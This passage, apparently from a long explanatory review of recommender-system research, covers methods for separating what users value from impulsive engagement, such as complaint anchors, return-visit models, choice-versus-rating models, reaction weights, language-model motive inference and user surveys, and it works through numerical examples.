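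An error can also go the other way. Milli and colleagues point out that if the algorithm has been trained to get clicks, users may click more on its selections for reasons unrelated to value. If the selected notifications include some clickbait, so that people click on 15% of the unvalued ones rather than 10%, then 75 unvalued items get clicks, the true press rate is 5/75, and the single press stands for 15 unvalued favourites. The correct answer is 0.75, but the platform would still calculate 0.83. This weakness matters because the platforms that most need a method to replace engagement are likely to have years of data from systems trained on clicks.

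For ranking, the order of the estimates matters more than their exact values, and the order is more robust. The overall share of valued items only rescales the results, as Milli and colleagues note. Changing the assumption about random notifications replaces the divisor of 0.10 with 0.30 for every action that follows a click, which brings the estimates closer together without reordering them. But an action that mostly follows clicks and one that mostly follows opens have different divisors, so their order can change with the assumptions. The order also depends on the model's structure, since lingering for 20 seconds comes far below retweeting under naive Bayes (0.019 against 0.680) but above it in the full model (0.991 against 0.956).

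### Who presses the button

People rarely complain, so estimates that rely on an anchor can be unreliable in small samples. In the example, the estimate for favourites depends on a single press. It would have been 1 with no presses, 0.67 with two, and 0.50 with three, which is no better than knowing nothing. With a million notifications instead of a thousand, about 1,000 of the favourites would have a press, and chance would typically move the estimate by only half a percentage point.

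Rare actions remain a problem even on that scale. In all three models, the probability that a user values a post they quote is exactly 1.0. The formula gives this result when the log contains no cases, or almost none, of someone quoting a post and also pressing "See less often". But many people quote posts to mock or correct them, and the models count those posts as valued because the people quoting them rarely or never pressed the button.

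However, the results aren't biased just because few people press the button. If only one user in a hundred ever presses it, but these users otherwise resemble everyone else, presses fall by the same proportion among favourites and among all clicked items, so the ratio between them stays the same. Some design changes don't affect the estimate either. If Twitter made the button twice as prominent and presses doubled everywhere, two presses divided by a rate of 0.20 would still give ten unvalued favourites. A hand-set weight on the button would need changing, as Instagram found with its bigger like button.

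The estimate is biased when willingness to complain is correlated with the behaviour being measured. Somebody who favourites a cousin's wedding photographs only out of courtesy may feel that pressing "See less often" is unkind. If people press the button on 5% of such unvalued favourites rather than 10%, the single press represents 20 items, and the true probability of value is 0.67 instead of 0.83. Analysts can't detect this bias from the log, because the model has no arrow between favouriting and complaining and so attributes any connection between them to value and clicking. Users who have never noticed the button can cause a similar bias if they also differ from other users in what they favourite.

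### The anchor as a definition

Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor and the arrows together define "value", and that designers can subtly change its meaning by changing them. Choosing an anchor is therefore much like choosing the target that the video app's team had to write down before collecting any data.

The man who enjoys outrage clips at night and regrets them in the morning would probably never press "See less often" while watching. A model anchored to that button would rate the clips as valuable to him. If the app asked him the next day whether he was glad to have watched them, and used "no" as the anchor, the same method would give them a low score. Neither anchor would capture his objection to misleading extracts in other people's feeds. The mathematics works equally well with any of these anchors, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

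Even "See less often" doesn't always mean what the model assumes. Someone who likes a post may press the button just to get fewer notifications, and the model would count the post as worthless to them. Milli and colleagues discuss a similar problem with using favourites as a positive anchor. People favourite posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely, so a favourite doesn't reliably show value. They recommend user research into why people behave as they do, but report none on their own anchor.

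A negative anchor also sets a rather low standard, because the model learns from complaints what unvalued items look like and counts everything else as valued. A post that changed someone's mind about a career and a mildly amusing joke both have V = 1. *Rethinking Click Models in Light of Carousel Interfaces* (2025) raises this objection against models of how people click through search results and recommendations. Many of these models use a hidden yes-or-no variable for satisfaction, which can represent the probability that someone was satisfied but not the degree. Degrees would matter to the film service with 20 silent-film fans, because a recommender that only predicts whether someone valued a film would still choose the popular titles.

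### Later uses of the idea

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, applied a much simpler version of the method to Facebook data, with no Bayesian network or hidden variable to estimate. Facebook offers six reactions to a post: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger. They took "love" as the anchor and assumed that a post is worth 1 to a user who reacts to it with "love". They set the value of each of the other reactions to its correlation with "love" across about 70 million web links shared on Facebook.

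They then worked out how much weight each reaction should have in a ranking. In their model, the best weight is the reaction's correlation with value divided by the variance of the platform's predictions of it. A reaction with a correlation of 0.8 and a prediction variance of 4 gets a weight of 0.2, while one with a correlation of 0.5 and a variance of 1 gets 0.5. A reaction that correlates more strongly with value can therefore deserve less weight if it is harder to predict, as rare actions often are.

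To test the weights, the researchers ranked links from each month of 2017 using weights calculated from the month before. These rankings did better on their measure of value than rankings based on Facebook's own weights, which at the time counted every other reaction as five likes. This isn't very surprising, because the measure of value came from the same correlations. The top links also included less misinformation, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from better-quality websites, which is more interesting because the researchers hadn't aimed for either. But the choice of anchor affects the weights here too. A reader who is grateful for an honest report about a local tragedy may react with "sorry", which is likely to count for less than a "love" on a picture of a puppy.

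The later paper, which Milli also co-wrote, gives two reasons why platforms might prefer simple weights to a hidden variable. Staff can understand a weight and change it, and automated models of value usually fail to account for people who post strategically. If a platform treats retweets as strong evidence of value, some accounts will start begging for them. Re-estimating the model regularly would partly correct for this, because begging should lead to more posts that people both retweet and complain about, but the correction would come only after the begging had worked for a while.

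YouTube recently tested a related idea on Shorts, its feed of short videos. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) also treats actions as imperfect measurements of something hidden, but it uses three hidden quantities instead of one yes-or-no variable. The first describes how much of the video a person watches, the second how likely they are to react at all, and the third whether the reaction is positive or negative. Several signals, including satisfaction surveys and negative feedback, fix the direction of the third quantity, so the model doesn't depend on a single anchor.

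Their model also partly corrects for differences in who presses the button. A separate component predicts each action from the video's length, the circumstances of the session and the user's general tendency to react, but not from how well the video suits the user. The hidden quantities then account for what this component fails to predict. A like is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from someone who likes everything than when it comes from someone who rarely likes anything. The final score leaves out the tendency to react, on the grounds that a reaction is not a sign of preference unless its direction is known.

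In three separately trained versions, videos that people liked and videos that got negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on the positive-or-negative scale. In a 14-day A/B test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. The Twitter study lacks this kind of live comparison. However, Chang and colleagues don't explain how YouTube measures enjoyment, so it is hard to judge how much better off viewers were.

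The YouTube results also show how few complaints there are to learn from. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the new model scored 0.319 at predicting likes but only 0.0054 at predicting dislikes, up from 0.0038 for the old system. A model that guessed at random would score about the same as the share of videos that get a dislike, so that share must be well below 1%. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) tries to separate what enriches people from what merely tempts them by combining behaviour with direct questions about the items on a platform and about what users could be doing elsewhere.

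## Other ways to infer value from behaviour

Researchers have also tried to infer what users value from evidence other than complaints, such as when people come back or how they rate what they chose. Logs don't record whether an action was valued or impulsive, so each approach needs an assumption to distinguish the two.

| Evidence | Assumption that separates value from impulse |
|---|---|
| Times of return visits | A valuable session keeps bringing people back for longer than a merely tempting one |
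| Choices and ratings | People give more weight to value when they rate something than when they choose it |
| A weighted sum of reactions | The platform already knows how closely each reaction follows value |
| A recording of the user's screen | A language model can work out why people do what they do |

### When people come back

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that it's impossible to tell from session length alone whether people wanted to stay. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) look instead at the decision to start a new session. They reason that people may scroll on impulse, but in the long run tend to return only to a platform useful to them.

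Impulse can also bring people back, as when someone picks up the phone again ten minutes after putting it down. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, assume that this pull fades quickly, while the effect of a useful session lasts. They express the idea with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Here the events are visits:

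visit rate = μ + the sum, over all past sessions, of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

In this formula, s is the time since a past session and μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past sessions. A session triggers α₁ extra visits on average through impulse and α₂ through its usefulness. The impulsive effect fades at rate β₁ and the useful effect at the slower rate β₂. The model describes each item by a list of features and each user by two lists, one for what tempts them and one for what is useful to them. α₁ increases with how closely the session's content matches the first list, and α₂ with how closely it matches the second.

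Suppose the man who regrets his outrage clips watches some of them one evening and a report on his town's housing plans another. The clips have α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and the report has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. With time measured in days, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. The table shows the extra visits that each session triggers directly.

| Session | Within 6 hours | From 6 to 24 hours | After the first day | Total |
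|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage clips | 0.275 | 0.181 | 0.044 | 0.5 |
| Housing report | 0.152 | 0.199 | 0.149 | 0.5 |

A platform that counts only return visits can't distinguish the two sessions. But after the first day, the housing report brings him back more than three times as often as the clips do. Given many sessions with different content, the platform can search for the values of α, β and μ that make the recorded visit times most probable.

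Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, only one set of values fits the pattern of visits, and that the estimates approach those values as the data grow. The proof uses the fact that the sum of two exponential decays can be split into its parts in only one way if the two decay at different rates. The sessions must also vary enough to show how the user responds to every feature.

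A further assumption, that what the platform shows in a session does not depend on when the user visited before, is harder to meet. Most feeds violate it because they learn from each visit and accumulate posts while users are away. A platform could avoid this by choosing the content of some sessions at random, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their simulations, but users might not enjoy those sessions much.

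All the tests used simulated users whose visits followed the model, so they show that the estimation works if the model is right, but not that real people behave that way. The method recovered the two kinds of preference well when β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, and badly when the two rates were equal. When what tempted a user conflicted even slightly with what was useful to her, a recommender that combined the two, as one based on engagement might, gave her about half the utility of one that used only the estimate of what was useful.

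The method also needs a lot of data. In the experiment on decay rates, Agarwal and colleagues used about a million sessions from one simulated user. At ten sessions a day, a real person would take about 280 years to produce that many. The paper suggests pooling data from people who behave alike. This would help, but a platform would first have to identify people who are alike in both what tempts them and what they value.

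### Whether habit also brings people back

The theorem separates fast effects from slow ones. Calling the slow effects "utility" is an assumption, and habit is the main reason to doubt it. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, payments still reduced phone use weeks after the payments stopped, so a habit can last much longer than a passing impulse. If outrage clips build a habit of opening the app at eleven every night, the model will attribute those later visits to the clips' utility.

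Agarwal and colleagues say they leave out long-term addiction, where people may keep visiting regardless of their experience on the platform. This is a reasonable way to keep a first model simple, but it excludes the users for whom a platform most needs to distinguish value from compulsion.

People can also stay away because a session was good. Someone who learns from a video how to fix a dripping tap has no reason to come back until they need help with something else. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a related effect, in which good recommendations raise a person's rate of use but long periods of use reduce their interest. A fall in visits could then mean that someone needs a rest from content they like.

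Return visits probably still contain some information about value. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention go together, and *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) links tolerating unwanted content to lower activity later. They expect their method to indicate value better than engagement does on average across users, even if the model is only roughly right. They also warn against simply maximising the number of daily users, because a platform could do that by making every session tempting enough to trigger another soon.

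### Choosing one thing and rating another

Ratings offer a way to separate value from impulse without waiting for people to return. *Recommendation and Temptation* gives each item two qualities for each user. Enrichment, u, is the benefit of consuming it, and temptation, v, is its immediate appeal. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but in different proportions:

choice score = λC × u + (1 − λC) × v

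rating score = λF × u + (1 − λF) × v

The user picks the available option with the highest choice score. The key assumption is that λF is larger than λC, so enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices. The researchers assume this because they think rating takes more reflection. They also cite a study of an online DVD rental service, in which the films people added to their queues differed from what they watched first.

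Take a user with λC = 0.4 and λF = 0.8, who can watch a compilation of talent-show disasters (A) or a documentary (B).

| | Enrichment u | Temptation v | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (talent show) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| B (documentary) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

She clicks on A but would rate B higher. If the platform knows both scores and both values of λ, it has two equations for each item and can solve them:

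u = [(1 − λC) × rating score − (1 − λF) × choice score] / (λF − λC)

For the talent show, this gives u = (0.6 × 0.34 − 0.2 × 0.62) / 0.4 = 0.2, and substituting u into either equation gives v = 0.9. If λF and λC were equal, the two scores would be identical and the formula would divide by zero. If they were only slightly different, small errors in the scores would change the estimate a lot. With λF at 0.45, an error of 0.02 in the rating score would shift the estimate of u by 0.24, compared with 0.03 when λF is 0.8.

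In practice, the platform doesn't know λC or λF and can't work them out from the four scores. Suppose it wrongly assumes that ratings reflect only enrichment, so λF = 1. It then estimates enrichment at 0.34 for the talent show and 0.70 for the documentary, and temptation at about 0.81 and 0.37. These values reproduce all four scores exactly. The documentary still ranks higher on enrichment, but some other pairs would be ranked in the wrong order. If λF is really 0.8, an item with u = 0.5 and v = 1 gets a rating score of 0.60, while a more enriching item with u = 0.6 and v = 0.4 gets only 0.56.

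The researchers' own procedure fits many users at once. It assumes that a few features determine how enriching and tempting each item is, which supplies some of the missing information. It works from which item each person picked, because choice scores are not observed. The researchers tested the procedure in simulations. The platform would still need to ask people how worthwhile their other activities are, because its log shows only that they left.

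### How an extra recommendation can do harm

A platform with estimates of u and v could recommend the most enriching items, but people may not choose them. A researcher who worked on *Recommendation and Temptation* subscribed to Netflix when it still posted DVDs, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

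The value a user gets also depends on what else the platform offers. If it offers our user only the documentary, and her alternative is a phone game with a choice score of 0.45, she watches the documentary and gets a value of 0.8. If it adds the talent show, she watches that instead and gets 0.2. The extra option leaves her worse off, whereas in the usual theory it can't hurt because people can ignore it.

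To decide what to offer, the platform needs to consider how likely she is to choose each item and what she would do otherwise. Suppose the game's choice score is 0.40 on half of her evenings and 0.56 on the others. The platform also has a popular-science show (C) whose enrichment and temptation are both 0.6, so its choice score is 0.60. The second-to-last column gives her average enrichment if her alternative is the game, worth 0.1 to her. The last column gives it if her alternative is exam revision, which is worth 0.9 and has the same choice scores as the game.

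| Recommendation | How often she picks it | Average enrichment, game as alternative | Average enrichment, revision as alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (talent show) | Always | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B (documentary) | Half the time | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| C (popular science) | Always | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nothing | – | 0.10 | 0.90 |

When the alternative is the game, the platform should recommend the popular-science show, although the documentary is more enriching. When she has an exam to revise for, it should recommend nothing, or something she will ignore, but a company that earns money from viewing is unlikely to welcome that advice.

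The paper's main theorem is that a platform can apply this rule one round at a time. If it always recommends the item with the highest average enrichment, given what the user might do instead, no long-term plan does better. The user always picks the most attractive item in a list, so the proof treats the list as that single item. It then shows that if a plan delays the best item for the current round, moving that item first never lowers the expected total.

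The theorem assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative the user has on a given evening, and that people's tastes stay the same. If watching popular science gave the user a taste for documentaries, the platform might do better by planning ahead.

In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the strategy gave people more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation alone, even when it had to estimate the quantities it needed. More surprisingly, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings when people's alternatives were worse than what the platform offered, because tempting items kept them away from those alternatives. Whether engagement is a bad target therefore depends partly on what people would do without the platform.

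The researchers also used 32 million real ratings from about 201,000 users of the film site MovieLens. The dataset didn't record which films the site had recommended or which ones people had passed over. They simulated the missing choices by treating each sampled rating as an evening's viewing and working out what a ratings-based recommender would have offered at the time. If someone had rated a film outside the sample, the researchers counted it as an outside option. They then fitted their model to this data, treated the estimates as the truth, and simulated 50 rounds of viewing, in which their strategy beat both a ratings-based and a click-based recommender.

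That is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The strategy did best in a simulation built from its own model, with no real users. The researchers also set λF to 1, which made ratings equal enrichment by definition, so the test couldn't check how far temptation affects ratings. A better test would show people different menus, record what they choose, and ask them some days later whether they were glad they chose it.

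The researchers think the approach applies to services such as Netflix and YouTube, where people pick something to watch. It suits X and Instagram less well because people there have more or less consumed a post by the time they have seen it, which leaves hardly any choice to model.

### Weights when producers respond

A platform that doesn't want to model temptation can keep its usual weighted sum and choose better weights. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli and colleagues measure how well an action reflects value by how much more likely a user is to take it on an item that is more valuable to them than on one that is less valuable. They call this difference value-faithfulness. If the user has a 10% chance of liking the better item and a 4% chance of liking the worse one, a like scores 0.06. If the chances of a click are 21% and 20%, a click scores only 0.01.

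The calculation requires knowing which item is better, so this approach can't discover value by itself. It needs a stand-in for value, such as user surveys or, in the Facebook test, the "love" reaction. Allowing for noise in the predictions changed the most heavily weighted reactions in that test from "love" and "like" to "love" and "wow".

They also consider how producers respond to the weights. In their model, two producers compete for first place in a user's feed. Each can put effort into getting more of a particular action without improving the item, for example by writing a misleading headline to get clicks. The best amount of effort is proportional to the action's weight divided by how hard the action is to manipulate. If clicks and shares have equal weights but shares are five times as hard to manipulate, producers will put five times as much effort into getting clicks as into getting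 shares.

Manipulation is equally hard for both producers, so they put the same effort into it and neither gains an advantage. The ranking is as good for the user as if nobody had tried to manipulate it. The best weights for users therefore don't depend on how easily actions can be manipulated, but the best weights for producers favour actions that are hard to manipulate, because producers then waste less effort.

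Producers waste the most effort trying to influence the ranking when predictions are moderately noisy. They have little reason to try when predictions are very noisy, because the order is mostly luck, or when predictions are very accurate, because the better item will almost certainly rank higher anyway.

The conclusion that users can ignore manipulation is the least convincing part of the model. The model holds an item's value fixed and determines only which item comes first, so in the model a reader loses nothing by opening an article that doesn't contain what its headline promised. Milli and colleagues quote leaked Facebook documents in which European political parties complained that a change in the ranking had pushed them towards more negative messages. If those messages were worse for readers, the harm remains even though every party sent them. Producers' efforts also don't cancel out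 if some find it easier than others to beg for shares. Milli and colleagues accept that models of strategic behaviour are often too simple, and their Facebook test left out producers' responses.

### Motives read by a language model

All these methods reduce what a person wants to a few numbers. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead use language models to describe people's motives in sentences. They want software to take into account why people do things as well as what they do, so that it doesn't simply help them repeat the same behaviour.

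Their system, developed at Stanford, takes screenshots while people use their computers, and works up from these in layers:

1. A model turns the screenshots into plain observations, such as "she asked for a more theoretical draft, then said the result was too pretentious".
2. At the end of each day, a second model looks for observations that conflict, contradict each other or form a pattern. It writes a possible motive for each group and lists the supporting observations. In this example, she may want AI to speed up her writing but also want to keep her own voice.
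3. The same model then compares the motives from different days. Those that recur in several settings are more likely to be lasting, and the system notes where each one seems to apply.

An observation can support several motives. Zhao and colleagues give the example of someone juggling administrative tasks. The tasks suggest a person who takes on too much if they have also volunteered for extra duties, but they may suggest procrastination if the person has important work unfinished. Combining observations lets the system find connections that a simple summary would miss, but the motive it infers depends on which observations the model happens to combine.

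Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves, giving 174 ratings in total. Half the statements came from the new system and half from an earlier one that mostly reports facts, such as which timer app someone uses. On a scale from −3 to 3, the new system's statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the participants are, compared with −0.37 for the earlier system's. The new statements were rated less accurate, averaging 1.30 compared with 1.72.

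Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system adds depth without sacrificing accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). But the new statements scored lower, and a study with nine participants could easily miss a real difference.

People's agreement is also an imperfect test of whether a motive is right. Psychologists have long known that people accept vague descriptions of their personality as accurate. One statement in the study said that a participant pursued several commitments without a single clear focus, which would fit many students. The researchers could check for this by mixing in statements about other participants and seeing whether people rate the statements about themselves as more accurate.

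A second study tested whether the inferred motives were useful. Twelve other people rated actions that an AI assistant proposed for their tasks. Some actions drew on the motives and others only on the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the actions that drew on motives scored 4.60 for meeting people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the others. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These ratings are better evidence than agreement with a description, because people were judging something they could use, although most of the ratings were of actions the assistant had not carried out.

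Several of the system's errors were plausible. It treated one participant's cooking with friends as a problem because it took time from his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad, and he briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray. Another participant had recorded her screen during spring break, and the system's description of her reflected that week. A third found some of the statements "dramatized". A wrongly inferred motive may be harder to notice than a wrong number in a ranking formula, which may produce an obviously bad feed, because the motive can come with a list of true observations that seem to support it.

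Zhao and colleagues suggest that a feed could use such motives to show fewer boastful posts to someone who tends to compare themselves with their peers, but neither study tested this. The system might detect that the man who watches outrage clips also opens his council's agendas and closes them after a minute. It could infer that he wants to take part in local politics but finds the documents dull, or that he likes political drama and has no interest in council business. It would then favour clearer reports on council business in the first case and more clips in the second.

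To learn this much, the system has to record nearly everything a person does on a computer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that others could use it for surveillance or persuasion, and recommend explicit consent and user control over what it collects. They also want users to help interpret their own behaviour, since an observer can't see all of its context. The participant who cooked with his friends could reject the system's conclusion because it was shown to him as a written sentence. He wouldn't have had that chance if a feed had used the conclusion to hide recipes without telling him.

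## Asking users what they value

The student whose cooking looked like a distraction could correct the system because the researchers asked him about it. Platforms also ask people about their recommendations, usually one post or video at a time. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged partly from viewer surveys, according to Fortune (2019). Search Engine Journal reports that Todd Beaupré of YouTube still describes surveys as a way to learn how viewers feel about the time they spend. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes a workshop where five of seven platforms said they used surveys about single items.

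To run such a survey, a platform has to choose a question, decide when and whom to ask, and predict how everyone else would have answered. It also has to account for the many people who ignore the question.

### Choosing the question

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers three answers: satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain that the third option means people don't have to guess when they have no clear opinion. Facebook Reels asks users how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). TikTok asks people whether they liked a video they had just watched, according to Yu, Wen and colleagues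 (2024) in *USM*, and YouTube asks for a rating of one to five stars. Facebook has also asked users whether a post was worth their time and whether they want to see more or fewer posts like it.

The same video can score well on one survey question and badly on another. Someone who watches outrage clips late at night might truthfully say that he is satisfied with a clip, that it matches his interests, and that it wasn't worth his time. If the app asks whether he wants more, he may not know whether it means tonight or in general. A team that has already written down its target can at least choose the question closest to it.

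Small changes in wording can also affect users' answers a lot. Workshop participants had often found that answers differed greatly depending on whether users were asked if a post angers them or if it would anger others. Survey designers use the indirect version to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. But it is also a different question, because a user can enjoy a clip that they expect to anger others.

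Participants said it is hard to get any answer except 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Most things are worth a few seconds of someone's time, so asking whether a post was worth their time barely separates a good post from an excellent one. YouTube once dealt with this by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five are favourable, which makes sense for a system that has to choose between hundreds of fairly good videos.

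YouTube asks people who give a video one or two stars for their reasons, because a low rating alone doesn't show what was wrong. In a separate survey, TikTok asks whether a video is suitable for the platform. People who answer "no" or "only for adults" then pick a reason, such as that the video is hateful, violent or uninteresting.

A company can also choose a question because it likes the answers. The workshop paper notes that a platform could try different wordings until the answers to an innocuous question justify a controversial change to its ranking. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may be a good aim, but a company that picks its question this way is mostly finding support for a decision it has already made.

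### When and whom to ask

Kuaishou shows its one-tap question at the bottom of the screen once someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. The delay gives viewers something to judge, but it also excludes anyone who leaves sooner, probably including many of the most disappointed viewers.

People surveyed during a video can't report regret they won't feel until the next morning. Some platforms therefore ask about the previous session when the user next opens the app. People have had time to reflect by then, but those who were unhappy enough not to return never see the question.

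Platforms usually choose at random which views or sessions to ask about. This is the main advantage of surveys over likes and complaints, which come only from people who decide to give them. But someone who watches 300 videos a day is then 30 times as likely to be asked about a view as someone who watches 10, so the average answer mostly reflects heavy users. A platform that wants to know about its typical user has to sample people first, or give each heavy user's answers less weight.

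Survey questions interrupt people, so platforms ask few. Kuaishou attaches its questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views, and people tap on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires. It therefore gets fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views.

### Predicting the missing answers

The platform needs an estimate for every video it might show, so it trains a model to predict how users would answer the survey. Meta trains its model on answers from randomly chosen sessions, after converting them from a five-point scale to yes or no. The inputs include the main ranking model's predictions about the user and the video, along with information about the user's behaviour and the video's content. The model learns how predicted engagement relates to users' answers, and it outputs the probability that a user would say the video matches their interests.

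Meta compared this model with its earlier rules for guessing people's interests. Precision, the share of predicted matches that users confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures imply that about 393 of every 1,000 rated videos were matches.

| Per 1,000 rated videos | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
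|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Wrongly predicted matches | 191 | 151 |

The new model is clearly better than the rules Meta had been using, but those rules were right slightly less often than always predicting "no match", which would have been right about 61% of the time. The new model is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it predicts people will say match their interests.

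Other platforms have similar trouble. One told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, such a model would pick the better of two random posts about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It is more useful for choosing a few posts from a large pool. The tenth of posts with the highest predictions would average about a third of a standard deviation above the pool's mean in users' answers. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some subjects or users than for others, so a good average could hide poor predictions on a subject such as politics.

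Survey answers are also so rare that behavioural data can outweigh them during training. Li and colleagues reserve a small part of Kuaishou's model for the answers, so that data on watching and liking can't overwrite what the model has learned from the surveys.

Both companies tested their models on live users. In Meta's test, with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Kuaishou ran a seven-day test in two parts of its service, where "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about half a per cent in both. Each company trained its model to predict the answers to a question and then measured success partly with the same question, so the gains show that the models worked as intended but can't show whether the companies chose the right question.

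Li and colleagues checked their questionnaire against behaviour. People who said they were dissatisfied with a video had engaged with it less than they usually did, and satisfied people had engaged more. This is reassuring, since answers unrelated to behaviour would be suspicious. But a survey is most useful where it disagrees with behaviour, and this check can't show whether those answers are right. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) instead treats Kuaishou's questionnaire answers as approximately true and measures how far behavioural predictions depart from them. That is reasonable only if the people who answer resemble those who don't.

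### Who answers

Suppose a video app shows 100,000 questionnaires, half to regular users and half to occasional ones. Regular users are happier with their videos and more willing to answer.

| Group | Questionnaires shown | Share satisfied | Response rate | Answers | "Satisfied" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 50,000 | 80% | 3% | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Occasional users | 50,000 | 40% | 1% | 500 | 200 |
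| Everyone | 100,000 | 60% | 2% | 2,000 | 1,400 |

The app would report that 70% of its users are satisfied, when the true figure is 60%. The error comes from the difference in response rates between the two groups, not from the low overall rate. If both groups had answered at a rate of 2%, the result would have been 60%, give or take about one percentage point. Sending ten times as many questionnaires would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 70%.

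TikTok corrects for such differences with a second model, which predicts how likely each person is to answer. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the person has answered before. Yu and colleagues then weight each answer by one divided by that probability, a method known as inverse propensity weighting:

corrected share = sum of 1/p for the "satisfied" answers ÷ sum of 1/p for all answers

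Here p is the probability of answering. Each answer from a regular user counts as 1/0.03, or about 33 people, and each answer from an occasional user counts as 1/0.01, or 100. The satisfied answers then represent 40,000 regular users and 20,000 occasional ones, which brings the estimate back to 60%.

The correction seems to help on TikTok. Yu and colleagues looked at the quarter of respondents to whom the second model gave the lowest chance of answering. They measured how often the survey model gave a higher dislike score to a video that someone disliked than to one that someone didn't. With weighting, this rose from 71% to about 86%. For videos that people called inappropriate, the equivalent figure rose only from 67% to 70%. These tests necessarily left out people who never answer.

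Weighting also fails if people's willingness to answer depends on what their answer would be. Suppose the occasional users still send 500 answers, but the satisfied ones are more likely to reply, so 320 of the answers are favourable instead of 200. The second model still assigns every occasional user a 1% chance of answering, because it has no data on who was satisfied. The weighted estimate is then 72%, although the true figure is still 60%. To detect this, the app would need another way to reach the people who didn't reply, such as paying a random sample of them to answer.

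Some people also tap an answer at random to get rid of the question, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. This has little effect on the results when opinions are fairly evenly divided, but a large one when the survey measures something rare. If 2% of videos are inappropriate and 5% of respondents choose yes or no at random, about 4.4% of answers will be complaints, and more than half of those will come from people answering at random.

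After TikTok deployed its survey model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These figures are more convincing than a better survey score because users who don't answer surveys can still report or dislike videos.

### Stated interests and the news people open

A service can ask people which subjects interest them, instead of asking about one item at a time. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared users' stated interests with six months of their clicks in a mobile news app. For 77% of 698 users, the category they opened most often was among their stated interests. Yet the average overlap between stated interests and the top three clicked categories was only 0.23.

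The overlap is the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose a woman says she is interested in politics, science, world news and culture, but mostly opens stories about politics, sport and crime. Only one of the six categories, politics, is on both lists, so her overlap is 1/6, or 0.17. If politics is what she opens most, she also counts towards the 77%.

The 77% is high partly because many people choose the same popular categories. When Park gave users each other's stated interests at random, the top category still matched 61.5% of the time, and the average overlap was 0.16. People's own choices therefore help predict what they will open, but only modestly.

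The low overlap doesn't mean people mostly ignored their stated interests, because someone who listed ten subjects and read about only three of them would score 0.3 even if every article fitted the list. Many users had also clicked only a few times, and the average overlap among those with at least ten clicks was 0.31.

Clicks are also an imperfect record of what people want. About 65% of the clicks in Park's data came from headline sections of the app, so a big news story could attract readers with no lasting interest in its subject. Park also had only the latest version of each user's stated interests. Some people may have edited theirs to fit what they were already reading, which would make their stated interests and their reading look more alike than they were at the start.

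### Asking people to build a feed

A list of topics or a rating of one video can't express what mix of videos someone wants in a feed. A viewer might enjoy each of ten videos about the same football match but want no more than two in a row. YouTube has asked people about the homepage as a whole, with answer options such as too many clickbait videos or too few videos from new topics. According to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, the company learned from surveys that people saw the same recommendations too often, and it has tested limits on how many times it can repeat one.

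In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to build a news feed. In a survey beforehand, participants spent one minute scrolling through eight real Facebook posts and reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues judged the quality of news sources mainly by ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores outlets' reliability out of 100, and counted a score of 60 or more as trustworthy.

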